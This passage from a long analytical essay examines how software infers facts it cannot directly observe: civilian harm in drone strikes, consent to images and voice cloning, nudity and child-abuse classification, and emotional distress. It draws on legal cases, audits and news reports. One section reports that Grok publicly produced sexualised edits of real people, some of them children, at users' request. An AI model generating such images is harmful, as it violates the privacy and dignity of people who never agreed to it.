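Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes rose. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike, which might be due to Maven, but looser rules for strikes are another obvious explanation. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Looser rules could produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, even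 with no change in technology.

The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars cannot compare strikes with and without Maven or establish that Maven caused the extra deaths. Its figures still weaken confident claims that Maven made strikes safer, since any such benefit was too small to reverse the trend.

The evidence from Afghanistan is more encouraging. Lewis's 2018 study for CNA describes how the international force there changed its planning of operations from 2009, partly by making more use of pattern-of-life analysis, in which analysts use surveillance and other intelligence to establish what normal civilian activity looks like in a place. The force also tightened its rules on air strikes and on when soldiers could fire at checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% in the first year and continued to fall, and that harm per operation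 also fell where they could measure it. Lewis found no apparent loss of military effectiveness.

Part of the improvement came from keeping better records. The force began tracking civilian casualties in 2008, originally to rebut outside allegations, and CNA's analysts later used the data to look for recurring mistakes. In January 2011 they noticed that harm rates were rising for several types of operation and warned the headquarters. It changed its procedures, and the rates fell.

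These comparisons have some of the same weaknesses as the Somali one. The force introduced many measures together, so the 20% is not the effect of pattern-of-life analysis alone. CNA was also reporting the success of changes it had helped design. But its analysts had the military's records of operations and could link particular changes to particular causes of harm, which Airwars could not do from outside.

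Pattern-of-life analysis uses much the same surveillance as a signature strike, but analysts first learn how civilians in a particular place behave, rather than only looking for behaviour they associate with militants. If they know that farmers in a valley often irrigate their fields at two in the morning, a man with a spade at that hour is much less suspicious.

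## Consent: inferring permission from records, reports and matches

Someone with full access to the facts could find out what the man with the spade was doing. But an investigator who has the original file of an adult's naked photograph may still be unable to tell whether that person wanted it online, because the file is the same either way. Consent depends on what the person agreed to, with whom, and whether they still agree.

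According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), consent is valid only if the person giving it is free, informed and competent. Data protection law also requires that consent be specific to a purpose and that people be able to withdraw it. In *Consent*, Simmons (1998) adds that there are limits on what people can agree to, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

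Of these conditions, specificity leaves the clearest trace, because a form or message can name the act, the recipient and the date. Withdrawal also leaves a trace if the person tells somebody who logs it. For capacity, a record may show that the person who agreed was an adult (a child cannot validly agree to sexual images), but it rarely shows whether they were drunk. A server log can show that an explanation was displayed, but not that anyone read it. Voluntariness leaves almost no trace, because a person who agrees under threat gives the same signature or spoken yes as a willing person.

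### A state of mind or a message

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* sorts theories into those that treat it as a mental state, as behaviour, or as a mixture of the two. Alexander (2014) defends the first view in *The Ontology of Consent*, arguing that to consent is to mentally waive one's objection to an act. On his account, saying yes is only evidence of the waiver, though acting without that evidence can make someone more blameworthy. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, rejects all three views and describes consent as an internal act followed by an external one.

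Suppose Anna has decided she would be glad for a friend to post a picture of her, but has told nobody, and the friend posts it. On Alexander's view, she consented, so the friend did not wrong her, however reckless he was. Others think consent must be communicated because its purpose is to give another person a reason they can recognise and act on, which an unexpressed decision cannot do. On their view, the friend had no permission.

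What a detector should look for depends on whether consent is communicative or a mental state. If it is communicative, a message from Anna saying "post it" is part of the consent, and a system that finds the message and can attribute it to her has found much of what it needs. If consent is a mental state, the message is only evidence of it, and a log of withdrawals will always be late, because consent ends when she changes her mind.

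European data protection law takes the outward view of consent and requires "a statement or ... a clear affirmative action". That is sensible for a law, since a company cannot read minds. But an accidental click is also an outward sign, and it is not consent on either the mental or the mixed view.

### Cookie banners, browser signals and apps

Cookie banners are probably the most common attempt to record consent by machine. On many sites, the banner converts a visitor's choice into a coded string that lists the purposes and companies the visitor accepted. Advertisers receive the string but cannot see what the visitor did.

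In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) compared the consent that websites recorded with the choices visitors made. Of 1,426 European sites, 141 recorded a yes before the visitor had chosen anything. The researchers tested 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, and 27 sites recorded a yes after the visitor had explicitly refused.

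An accurate record of a visitor's choice can still mislead if the consent banner pushed them towards one answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined banners on 680 popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of European law, which requires, for example, that refusing be as easy as accepting. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Moving the button presumably did not change the participants' views on tracking, so roughly one choice in five depended on the banner's design rather than on those views.

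Bollinger and colleagues (2022) later audited almost 30,000 sites and found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of them. Their audit counted more kinds of violation, including misleading expiry dates, and relied partly on a classifier to predict each cookie's purpose, so the result does not show that banners had become much worse.

Browser signals let people state a preference once. In 2012, Microsoft decided to switch on the first such signal, Do Not Track, by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, objected that a default expressed Microsoft's choice and not the user's. The same reasoning counts against pre-ticked boxes, which the EU's highest court rejected as consent in 2019. California now requires businesses to treat a successor, Global Privacy Control, as a valid objection to the sale of personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer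 Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about its failure to honour such signals.

These signals record refusal, which is easier to establish than the consent a banner is meant to record. A refusal counts even if the person is poorly informed or cannot say exactly what they are refusing, whereas consent must meet all the conditions for validity. The absence of a signal does not mean the person has consented.

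Consent apps try to record agreement to sex. A Danish app, iConsent, launched in 2021 after the country adopted a consent-based rape law. One partner sent a request, and the other could grant permission for a single act within 24 hours and withdraw it at any time. This design made permission specific and revocable, but a person who wants to stop during sex is unlikely to open an app to say so, and someone under threat can be forced to grant permission. In both cases the app would still show consent, and that record would help the perpetrator in court.

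### Asking the speaker to say so

Software can clone a voice from a short recording, which anyone can take from an online video. Some services therefore require the speaker to record a statement of permission. Microsoft has the speaker give their name and acknowledge that a named company will use recordings of their voice to create a synthetic one. Speech recognition checks the words. A second program converts the statement and the training recordings into lists of numbers describing each voice, and accepts the speaker if the lists are similar enough. Other services display a new sentence and allow only a short time to read it, so that an impostor cannot have a recording ready.

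This is much better than a ticked box because it ties the permission to the person whose voice is being cloned. But it shows only that a matching voice spoke the words. Someone could use a clone from a laxer service to speak the sentence. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical way to ensure the speaker had agreed.

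A genuine consent statement can also be too broad. Microsoft's statement names the company but not the uses, so an actor who thinks she is recording an audiobook could later hear her voice advertising a casino. The contract may forbid that use, but the voice check cannot detect whether a use is allowed.

### Reports and perceptual hashes

Records and live statements are evidence of permission. Another approach is to wait until someone complains that permission is missing, then use hash matching to find other copies of the image.

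A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that changing a single bit of a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, whereas similar pictures have similar perceptual hashes. Only a perceptual hash can therefore recognise a photograph that someone has resized or saved in another format. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, divides it into parts and takes measurements from them. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it then compares pictures by the distance between their measurements.

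A toy version shrinks the picture to a three-by-three grid and measures each square's brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It writes 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the others.

| Picture | Brightness of the nine squares | Average | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 180 60 / 190 120 50 / 90 70 40 | 111 | 110 110 000 | – |
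| Brightened copy | 220 200 80 / 210 140 70 / 110 90 60 | 131 | 110 110 000 | 0 |
| Copy with a white label in one corner | 200 180 60 / 190 120 50 / 90 70 250 | 134 | 110 100 001 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 50 60 210 / 40 130 190 / 60 170 200 | 123 | 001 011 011 | 7 |

If the program accepts up to two differing bits as a match, it finds both copies and rejects the unrelated picture. The label covers one square but changes two bits, because it also raises the average above the brightness of the middle square. A bigger label or a heavy crop would push the copy past the limit, and a looser limit would start to match unrelated pictures. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, works on the same principle with 256 bits and a more elaborate measure of light and dark. A common setting accepts up to 31 differing bits, whereas two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128.

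StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, applies this to intimate images of adults (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images). Someone who fears that a picture will spread selects it on their phone or computer and confirms that they are the person in it. The software calculates the hash on the device, and only the hash leaves it. Participating platforms compare the hash with what their users upload and review matches under their own rules. The person receives a case number and can later withdraw the case. An American service for images taken when the person was a minor works similarly. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that the American service's web page contains code for PDQ and that the original image never leaves the reporter's device.

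Nothing in this process detects consent. If a performer sells a video on her own page and a stranger reposts it elsewhere, the two copies have the same hash, although she consented to only one of them. Two people in the same picture may also disagree about publishing it. A match applies one person's statement to other copies, even if the statement is false, so a platform needs to know who made the statement and which uses it covers.

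Matching also cannot keep up with new images. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that generative AI can quickly produce many distinct pictures of the same victim. Each would have its own hash, so she would have to report each one.

### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) now requires platforms to act on such statements. It defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" given without force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Under the Act's criminal provisions, agreeing to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication, and neither does sending it to somebody.

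A platform has little means of applying this demanding definition, so it uses a properly completed removal request as its proxy for the absence of consent. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information about why. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

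The criminal part also uses proxies. For a real photograph of an adult, the prosecution must prove, among other things, that the subject had a reasonable expectation of privacy and had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting. It does not have to prove directly that consent was missing. The offence names lack of consent as an element only for AI-made or altered images of adults.

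The extent of the duty to find copies is also unclear. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that nobody yet knows what counts as "reasonable efforts" and recommends that platforms consider perceptual hashing. A strict reading of "identical" might require only a cryptographic hash, which anyone could evade by trimming one row of pixels.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, and opened a website for complaints about platforms. According to Orrick, it warned a dozen companies the next day. The FTC describes them as "nudify" services, which turn clothed photographs into sexualised ones, and said they appeared to have no removal process. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down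 your intimate images* (2026) still invited reports of platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found a way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting routes were hard to find or required an account. A platform that accepts reports may not act on them. When researchers tested X's reporting system in 2024, X failed to remove the deepfake nudes they flagged.

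*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for publishing a fake is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, so the case reveals little about how courts will treat publication alone.

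### False complaints

Critics expect people to use the removal process against lawful images. Techdirt objects that the Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and gives people whose posts are removed no right to appeal. A platform risks a fine if it leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

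The older copyright system gives some reason to worry about false complaints. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes how one briefly suppressed an article about a marketing firm. That system at least has a procedure for restoring material, though a slow one. But the new Act covers only intimate images of identifiable people, so a complaint against an ordinary news article should clearly fail. A satirical nude of a politician is a harder case, because the criminal offences for images of adults exclude matters of public concern, but the removal process has no such exception.

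The main reply is that only the person depicted can say whether they consented. Techdirt concedes that their report may be the only way for a platform to be sure that an image is non-consensual and not lawful adult pornography. It also accepts that the Act could do a lot of good, since victims live with the fear that anyone who searches for their name will find the pictures. Support in Congress was nearly unanimous. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and more than 100 organisations endorsed it, according to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general.

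The protection for platforms is also narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it covers only good-faith removals "based on facts or circumstances from which the unlawful publishing ... is apparent". But a platform that receives thousands of requests will find it cheaper to remove an image than to test that wording in court.

Leaving up a non-consensual image is worse than wrongly removing a lawful one, because an image left online for a week may have spread beyond recall, while a platform can restore one it removed. That justifies acting quickly on weak evidence, as long as platforms do restore lawful images. The Act does not require restoration, which seems a worse flaw than the 48-hour deadline. A sex worker whose harasser files a complaint every week could lose her income without any platform breaking the law. Platforms could add an appeal voluntarily, and Congress could penalise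 false statements without slowing removal.

The public does not know how often false complaints occur. The Act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive, reject or reverse, and Techdirt has asked them to publish these figures. Even these figures would undercount false complaints, because a removal that nobody can appeal is never recorded as a mistake.

### Sexualised edits of real people

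A service that generates images has to judge consent before anyone complains. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly complied. Some of the people pictured were children. Techdirt reports that Musk joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would suffer consequences. In mid-January, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

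The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That figure included images made from text alone as well as edits of real photographs, so it does not measure how many people Grok undressed without consent. Neither the group nor a filter can tell from a finished image who agreed to it.

A filter must infer that the person pictured is real and that permission is absent. Photographic detail or a resemblance to someone famous is some evidence that the person is real, although a good AI portrait of an invented person looks real too. The filter has almost no evidence about permission, since the user may be editing a picture of herself, of a willing partner or of a classmate. A service could require a live selfie and allow people to edit only pictures of themselves, much as voice-cloning services match a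 speaker to a sample, but this would block edits of the willing partner as well as the classmate.

xAI forbids users to make nude deepfakes without the subject's consent, according to its legal complaint as reported by MPR News (2026). A user can break this rule without giving the software any sign of it. xAI also says that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

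Minnesota's law, in force from 1 August 2026, does not depend on consent. It bars companies from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part the original photograph did not. Software can compare the two pictures without knowing whether the subject consented. Indicator found that TikTok's online form similarly offers to take down explicit deepfakes "regardless of whether the individual is believed to have provided consent".

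A drawback of the Minnesota ban is that it also covers people who consented. xAI makes this argument in its lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. Techdirt, which is critical of the company, calls the law badly drafted for the same reason. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, and no court has yet decided whether it violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

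Minnesota's rule is the better of the two for software, because a company can follow it and an outsider can test whether the company does. The loss to consenting adults also looks small compared with the harm to people whom strangers undress with such software. The law exempts work that requires technical or artistic skill, so an adult who wants such a picture could still hire someone to make it, and that person could ask the subject for permission.

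## Nudity and child abuse: classifying an image without its context

Minnesota could build its ban around body parts because software can find them in a picture. Platforms had long based their own nudity rules on body parts too. But whether a picture is pornography, a medical record, a news photograph or evidence of a crime against a child also depends on who took it, why, and for whom, and an image file rarely contains that information.

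### From a written rule to a score

Meta's rule on adult nudity shows how a company can define "sexual" in terms a machine can detect. Meta bans most nudity on Facebook and Instagram, partly because it offends some users and partly to keep out images of children and of people who have not consented. Its definition of nudity includes "uncovered female nipples", except in health-related contexts such as breast cancer awareness, according to *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a decision by the Oversight Board, the outside body that Meta pays to review its moderation.

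A rule like this leaves many cases open, such as sheer fabric or body paint, so a company also needs guidelines for the annotators who label its training pictures. A neural network trained on those labels scores each new picture, and if the score is above a set threshold, the software may delete the picture, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Annotators can apply the first half of Meta's rule by looking at a picture, but to apply the exception they would need to know why someone posted it, which they can only guess from what the picture shows.

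The network may also learn something other than the rule. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three detectors of "not safe for work" content on about 22,700 everyday photographs of people. With a threshold of 0.7, one detector wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in a collection gathered from the web. In a second collection, the figures were 5.1% and 0.8%. The other two detectors also flagged women more often, though by much smaller margins. The first detector made only one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people.

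The researchers then masked random parts of the pictures to see which parts affected that detector's score most. These were usually faces, especially women's, and bare skin seemed to matter less. In one picture, a woman's face raised the score more than the man beside her, who was wearing much less. Presumably most of the pornography in the training data showed women, so a woman's face became a proxy for pornography. Another detector, which compares each picture with 17 undisclosed concepts, flagged sausages and doughnuts.

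Leu and colleagues counted only false positives, partly because they did not want to download pornography, so their audit does not show how much each detector misses. They also treated every photograph as harmless, although they mention that some had a more sexual tone. If more of those photographs showed women than men, part of the gap comes from the pictures rather than the detectors.

A test by two journalists avoids that problem by keeping the body the same. In The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), one of them, Gianluca Mauro, photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool scored the picture below 22% for "raciness". The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when the bra was only next to him. The tool scored two women in underwear at 96% and two men in underwear at 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph showing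 how to examine a breast as sexually explicit, with 82% confidence.

Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest more false flags for women than for men. A few pictures can't show whether that holds on average, but the bra test does show that a garment can determine the score. Some evidence of a gender difference comes from *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), which found that two of three detectors wrongly flagged significantly more artworks showing women than artworks showing men.

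Researchers sometimes use these detectors for measurement, so the detectors' bias affects their findings. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applies one to AI-generated portraits to study how image generators sexualise people, but notes that such detectors tend to flag women more often than men. Its counts therefore reflect both the generators' bias and the detector's.

### Exceptions that depend on purpose

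In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier correctly detected the nipples and removed the post, but Facebook's software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", written on the picture in Portuguese, which indicated that an exception to the nudity rule applied. The company restored the post in December, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case and the campaign month had ended. The Board said that such errors probably affect mainly women, because the rule treats male and female nipples differently.

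In July 2021, Meta improved its software's recognition of text in pictures. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that, over 30 days in 2023, this change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. That figure does not measure how many posts the software still removed wrongly. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes 15 more mistakes from October and November 2024, including the removal of cartoons that explained symptoms and pictures of nipple tattoos after mastectomies. Meta had declined to guarantee that a person would review every appeal.

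A moderator who judges an image alone can make the same mistake as a classifier. In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of Kim Phuc, a Vietnamese girl running naked from a napalm attack, after the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted it. DW's *Facebook's Zuckerberg blasted for censorship* (2016) reports a newspaper editor's complaint that the company then banned Egeland for criticising the removal. Facebook also deleted the photograph from Kim Phuc's own page, according to the South China Morning Post. After Norway's prime minister joined the protest, the company restored the picture and accepted that its historical importance could outweigh the ban on nudity. The photograph shows a naked child in pain, but a moderator needs outside knowledge to recognise the war, the picture's place in history and Kim Phuc's wish, as an adult, to share it.

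### Known images and new ones

A company can decide once whether to allow a famous photograph, then use hash matching to recognise copies of it. Meta's lists can include images to leave up as well as images to delete. Matching works without a definition of what makes an image abusive, because people have already judged each image on the list.

The most important hash lists cover child sexual abuse material. American companies that become aware of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list. At the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies had access to it. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports.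 Matching can find these copies without anyone having to look at them again.

The method also repeats any mistake in the list. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer at Meta wrongly added a drawing of police violence to a list of material from criminal organisations, and the software removed copies across Facebook. Of 215 users who appealed, 210 won, yet the drawing stayed on the list until the Board intervened. Meta uses the same kind of system to detect child exploitation material. NCMEC's repeated reviews should make errors on its list rarer, but someone accused of sharing child abuse images may be less willing to complain publicly than someone who posted a cartoon.

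A new abuse image is not on any list of known images, and the child in it may still be in danger of abuse. In 2018 Google developed a classifier to find such images and offered it to other companies. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that Google trained it on potentially illegal material from users' accounts and on innocent pictures, so that it would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

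### Two fathers and their photographs

In February 2021 a San Francisco father called Mark photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. A doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

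The software had correctly detected explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator then checks whether flagged pictures meet the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. That definition requires more than nudity, and Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these offences, told the newspaper that medical images do not meet it. But the moderators had no diagnosis with the pictures. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, and it said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The reviewers then searched the rest of the account and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video, but thought it showed his wife and son waking up one morning.

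The San Francisco police obtained everything in Mark's Google account, and the investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He could not tell Mark this by phone or email, because Mark had lost both along with the account. In Houston, a day after Mark's troubles began, a father called Cassio photographed his son at a paediatrician's request, and Google flagged him too. A detective quickly cleared Cassio after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, which provided context that the picture did not.

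Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account and stood by both decisions. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* includes a later update from the newspaper's reporter, Kashmir Hill, that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some data that had gone to the police.

Google changed its appeals process at the end of 2022 and now considers a second appeal with more information for some violations. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes Hill's report on a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months, and Google reinstated her account only after Hill's newspaper asked about it.

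### The case for accepting some error

Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts. If one in a thousand of those closures had been a mistake, about 270 people would have been in the fathers' position. The public does not know the true rate, but Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands" of similar cases, since few people would publicise such an accusation.

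Child-protection organizations argue that a missed image can leave a child with an abuser. Fallon McNulty, who manages NCMEC's CyberTipline, told The New York Times that Google's ability to spot new images was an example of the system working as it should. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of those reports, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

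The volume of reports is a poor measure of the benefit. About 52% of the reported images and 72% of the videos were duplicates, and more than 10% of the companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC itself warns in *Data Insights* that its counts are not a proxy for the number of children abused. In 2021 it told the police about more than 4,260 "potential new child victims", a figure offered as evidence of success that wrongly included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

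The argument for a low threshold is strong at the first stages. Missing an abused child is much worse than asking a moderator to look at an innocent picture, so many false flags are tolerable. An investigator can also collect evidence that the moderator lacks. But a police inquiry is a heavier burden than a moderator's check, and a parent could lose custody if it went wrong, so that check matters a great deal. The argument doesn't support keeping an account closed after the police have investigated and found no crime, because by then the closure protects no child.

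Hessick suspects that companies find it easier to refuse service than to decide which family photographs are appropriate. The Oversight Board takes a better position on what platforms should do. It accepts that software may have to remove child abuse images quickly, as long as companies audit a sample of removals and let people appeal to a human reviewer.

### When there is no date of birth

A real child in a photograph has a true age, even if no viewer knows it. NCMEC's analysts label files with an estimated age range, which the police may later check by identifying the child. An invented person in an AI-generated picture has no true age, so "minor" can mean only that the figure looks like one or that its maker described it as one. Software can still estimate an age from the face, but an evaluator can measure only whether the estimate agrees with those of human viewers, who may disagree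 with each other.

Many AI-made images involve real children. An offender may alter a photograph of a classmate or reuse pictures of an earlier victim, and the child then has an actual age, as in any other case. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025.

American law has moved between these two meanings of "minor". In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that "appear to be" of minors. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because the justification for banning child pornography had rested on the abuse of real children in making it, and because the wording could cover films in which adults play teenagers. In 2003 Congress replaced it with a narrower rule on computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from pictures of a real minor. It also created an offence covering obscene images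 of children, for which prosecutors must prove that the image is obscene but not that the child exists. A separate provision covers altered pictures of identifiable children.

Britain adopted an appearance test much earlier. Its law has covered "pseudo-photographs" since 1994, and it treats one as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. The European Union's 2011 directive also included people "appearing to be a child", but let member states make an exception if the person was in fact 18 or over. An invented figure cannot qualify for that exception because it has no actual age.

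Under the British rule, an invented figure's apparent age is the legal criterion itself, so a classifier no longer uses it as a proxy. This makes the classifier's task more coherent, but figures who look about 18 are no easier to classify. A company that runs an image generator can handle these cases by refusing to sexualise any figure who looks remotely close to 18. This restriction takes little from real adults, who lose access only to a picture.

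Investigators have to separate generated images from photographs to know whether a real child is in danger. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-made, while the reporting companies had marked just over 11,000. The number of reports connected to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. However, 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had scanned AI training data and supplied nothing that investigators could act on.

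### Bath time and pranks

The Dutch family-vlog project faced a problem like the fathers', but with videos that parents had chosen to publish. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues considered defining nudity by a fixed percentage of exposed skin and saw that this could make ordinary care, such as bathing a toddler, look suspect. Tagging scenes as "bathing" or "medical" would restore some of the context but also create a catalogue of the family's most private moments.

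Moving the threshold would not solve this. A detector trained on adult bodies might miss potty training and baths, which were among the scenes the journalist wanted to count. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless care. These are predictions, but the audit by Leu and colleagues provides some evidence for them. One detector they tested wrongly flagged 9.1% of pictures of children under 15, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64, and many of the flagged pictures showed babies who were undressed or wearing only a nappy. But the detector that did worst on women flagged children less often than adults.

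Even a perfect skin detector would not show whether the videos expose children to sexual attention, which is what the journalist wanted to know. A parent can do nothing wrong in bathing a child and still cause harm by publishing the footage, depending on who watches it.

The proposed emotion labels had a similar weakness. A label such as "sad" or "fearful" could suggest neglect when a child was acting, playing or briefly cross. Adding up these labels across a channel also assumes that an expression means the same thing in a prank video as in any other.

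## Distress: reading inner states from faces, voices and text

A child in a prank video may be frightened or only acting, and nobody can directly check which is true. Developers who want software to detect distress therefore have to base their labels on people's reports of their own feelings, observers' judgments, actors' portrayals of emotions, or later events such as suicide attempts.

These sources can conflict about the same person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal, but she had confided in ChatGPT for months, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. A training set would have labelled her as not at risk if it was built from her therapist's knowledge, and as at risk if it was built from the log.

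Physical measurements do not settle disagreements about what a person is feeling. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on faces and emotions and found no measure of the body or brain that reliably tells one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers must decide by other means that a person is angry before they can look for signs of anger, so what they call accuracy is agreement between people's judgements. The reasoning can also become circular. Barrett and colleagues cite an ultrasound study in which researchers interpreted brow-knitting in 20-week-old fetuses as distress, although the scans were brief, the mothers were at rest, and there was no evidence of distress apart from the facial movement.

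### From muscle movements to a score

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, breaks visible facial movements down into "action units", each corresponding to a muscle or group of muscles. Unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, for instance, and unit 4 lowers the brow. Coders record which units appear and how strongly. The system only describes movement and does not specify what the person feels, if anything.

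Coders train for weeks and work through video frame by frame, so researchers have tried to automate this work. Barrett and colleagues report that software matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms coded everyday pictures with less than 83% accuracy. They scored below 0.65 on a stricter measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed movements and false detections. Software has presumably improved since then, but more accurate coding still only describes the face.

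Turning that description into a score takes a further rule. Pain researchers often use a formula that Prkachin and Solomon published in 2008:

pain score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Coders rate five facial movements from 0 to 5: lowered brow (AU4), raised cheeks (AU6), tightened eyelids (AU7), wrinkled nose (AU9) and raised upper lip (AU10). The score is the sum of the brow rating, the higher of the cheek and eyelid ratings, and the higher of the nose and lip ratings, plus 1 if the eyes are closed (AU43). The maximum is 16. A patient with closed eyes and ratings of 3 for the brow, 2 for the cheeks, 4 for the eyelids, 1 for the nose and 2 for the lip scores 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. Someone straining to lift a heavy box might score as high.

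Emotion software can follow similar rules, such as treating a scowl as anger, or it can skip the action units and learn directly from observers' labels. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, training a network on 342,546 ratings of faces in YouTube clips. The network predicts what share of raters would apply each emotion word to a face. A score of 0.8 for fear would mean that about 80% of raters would choose "fear", not that there is an 80% chance the person is afraid.

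### How much a face reveals

Software that infers anger from a scowl depends on how often angry people scowl and how often scowling people are angry. Barrett and colleagues found weak evidence that angry people reliably scowl. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, which means a detector that relied on scowls would miss anger about 75% of the time.

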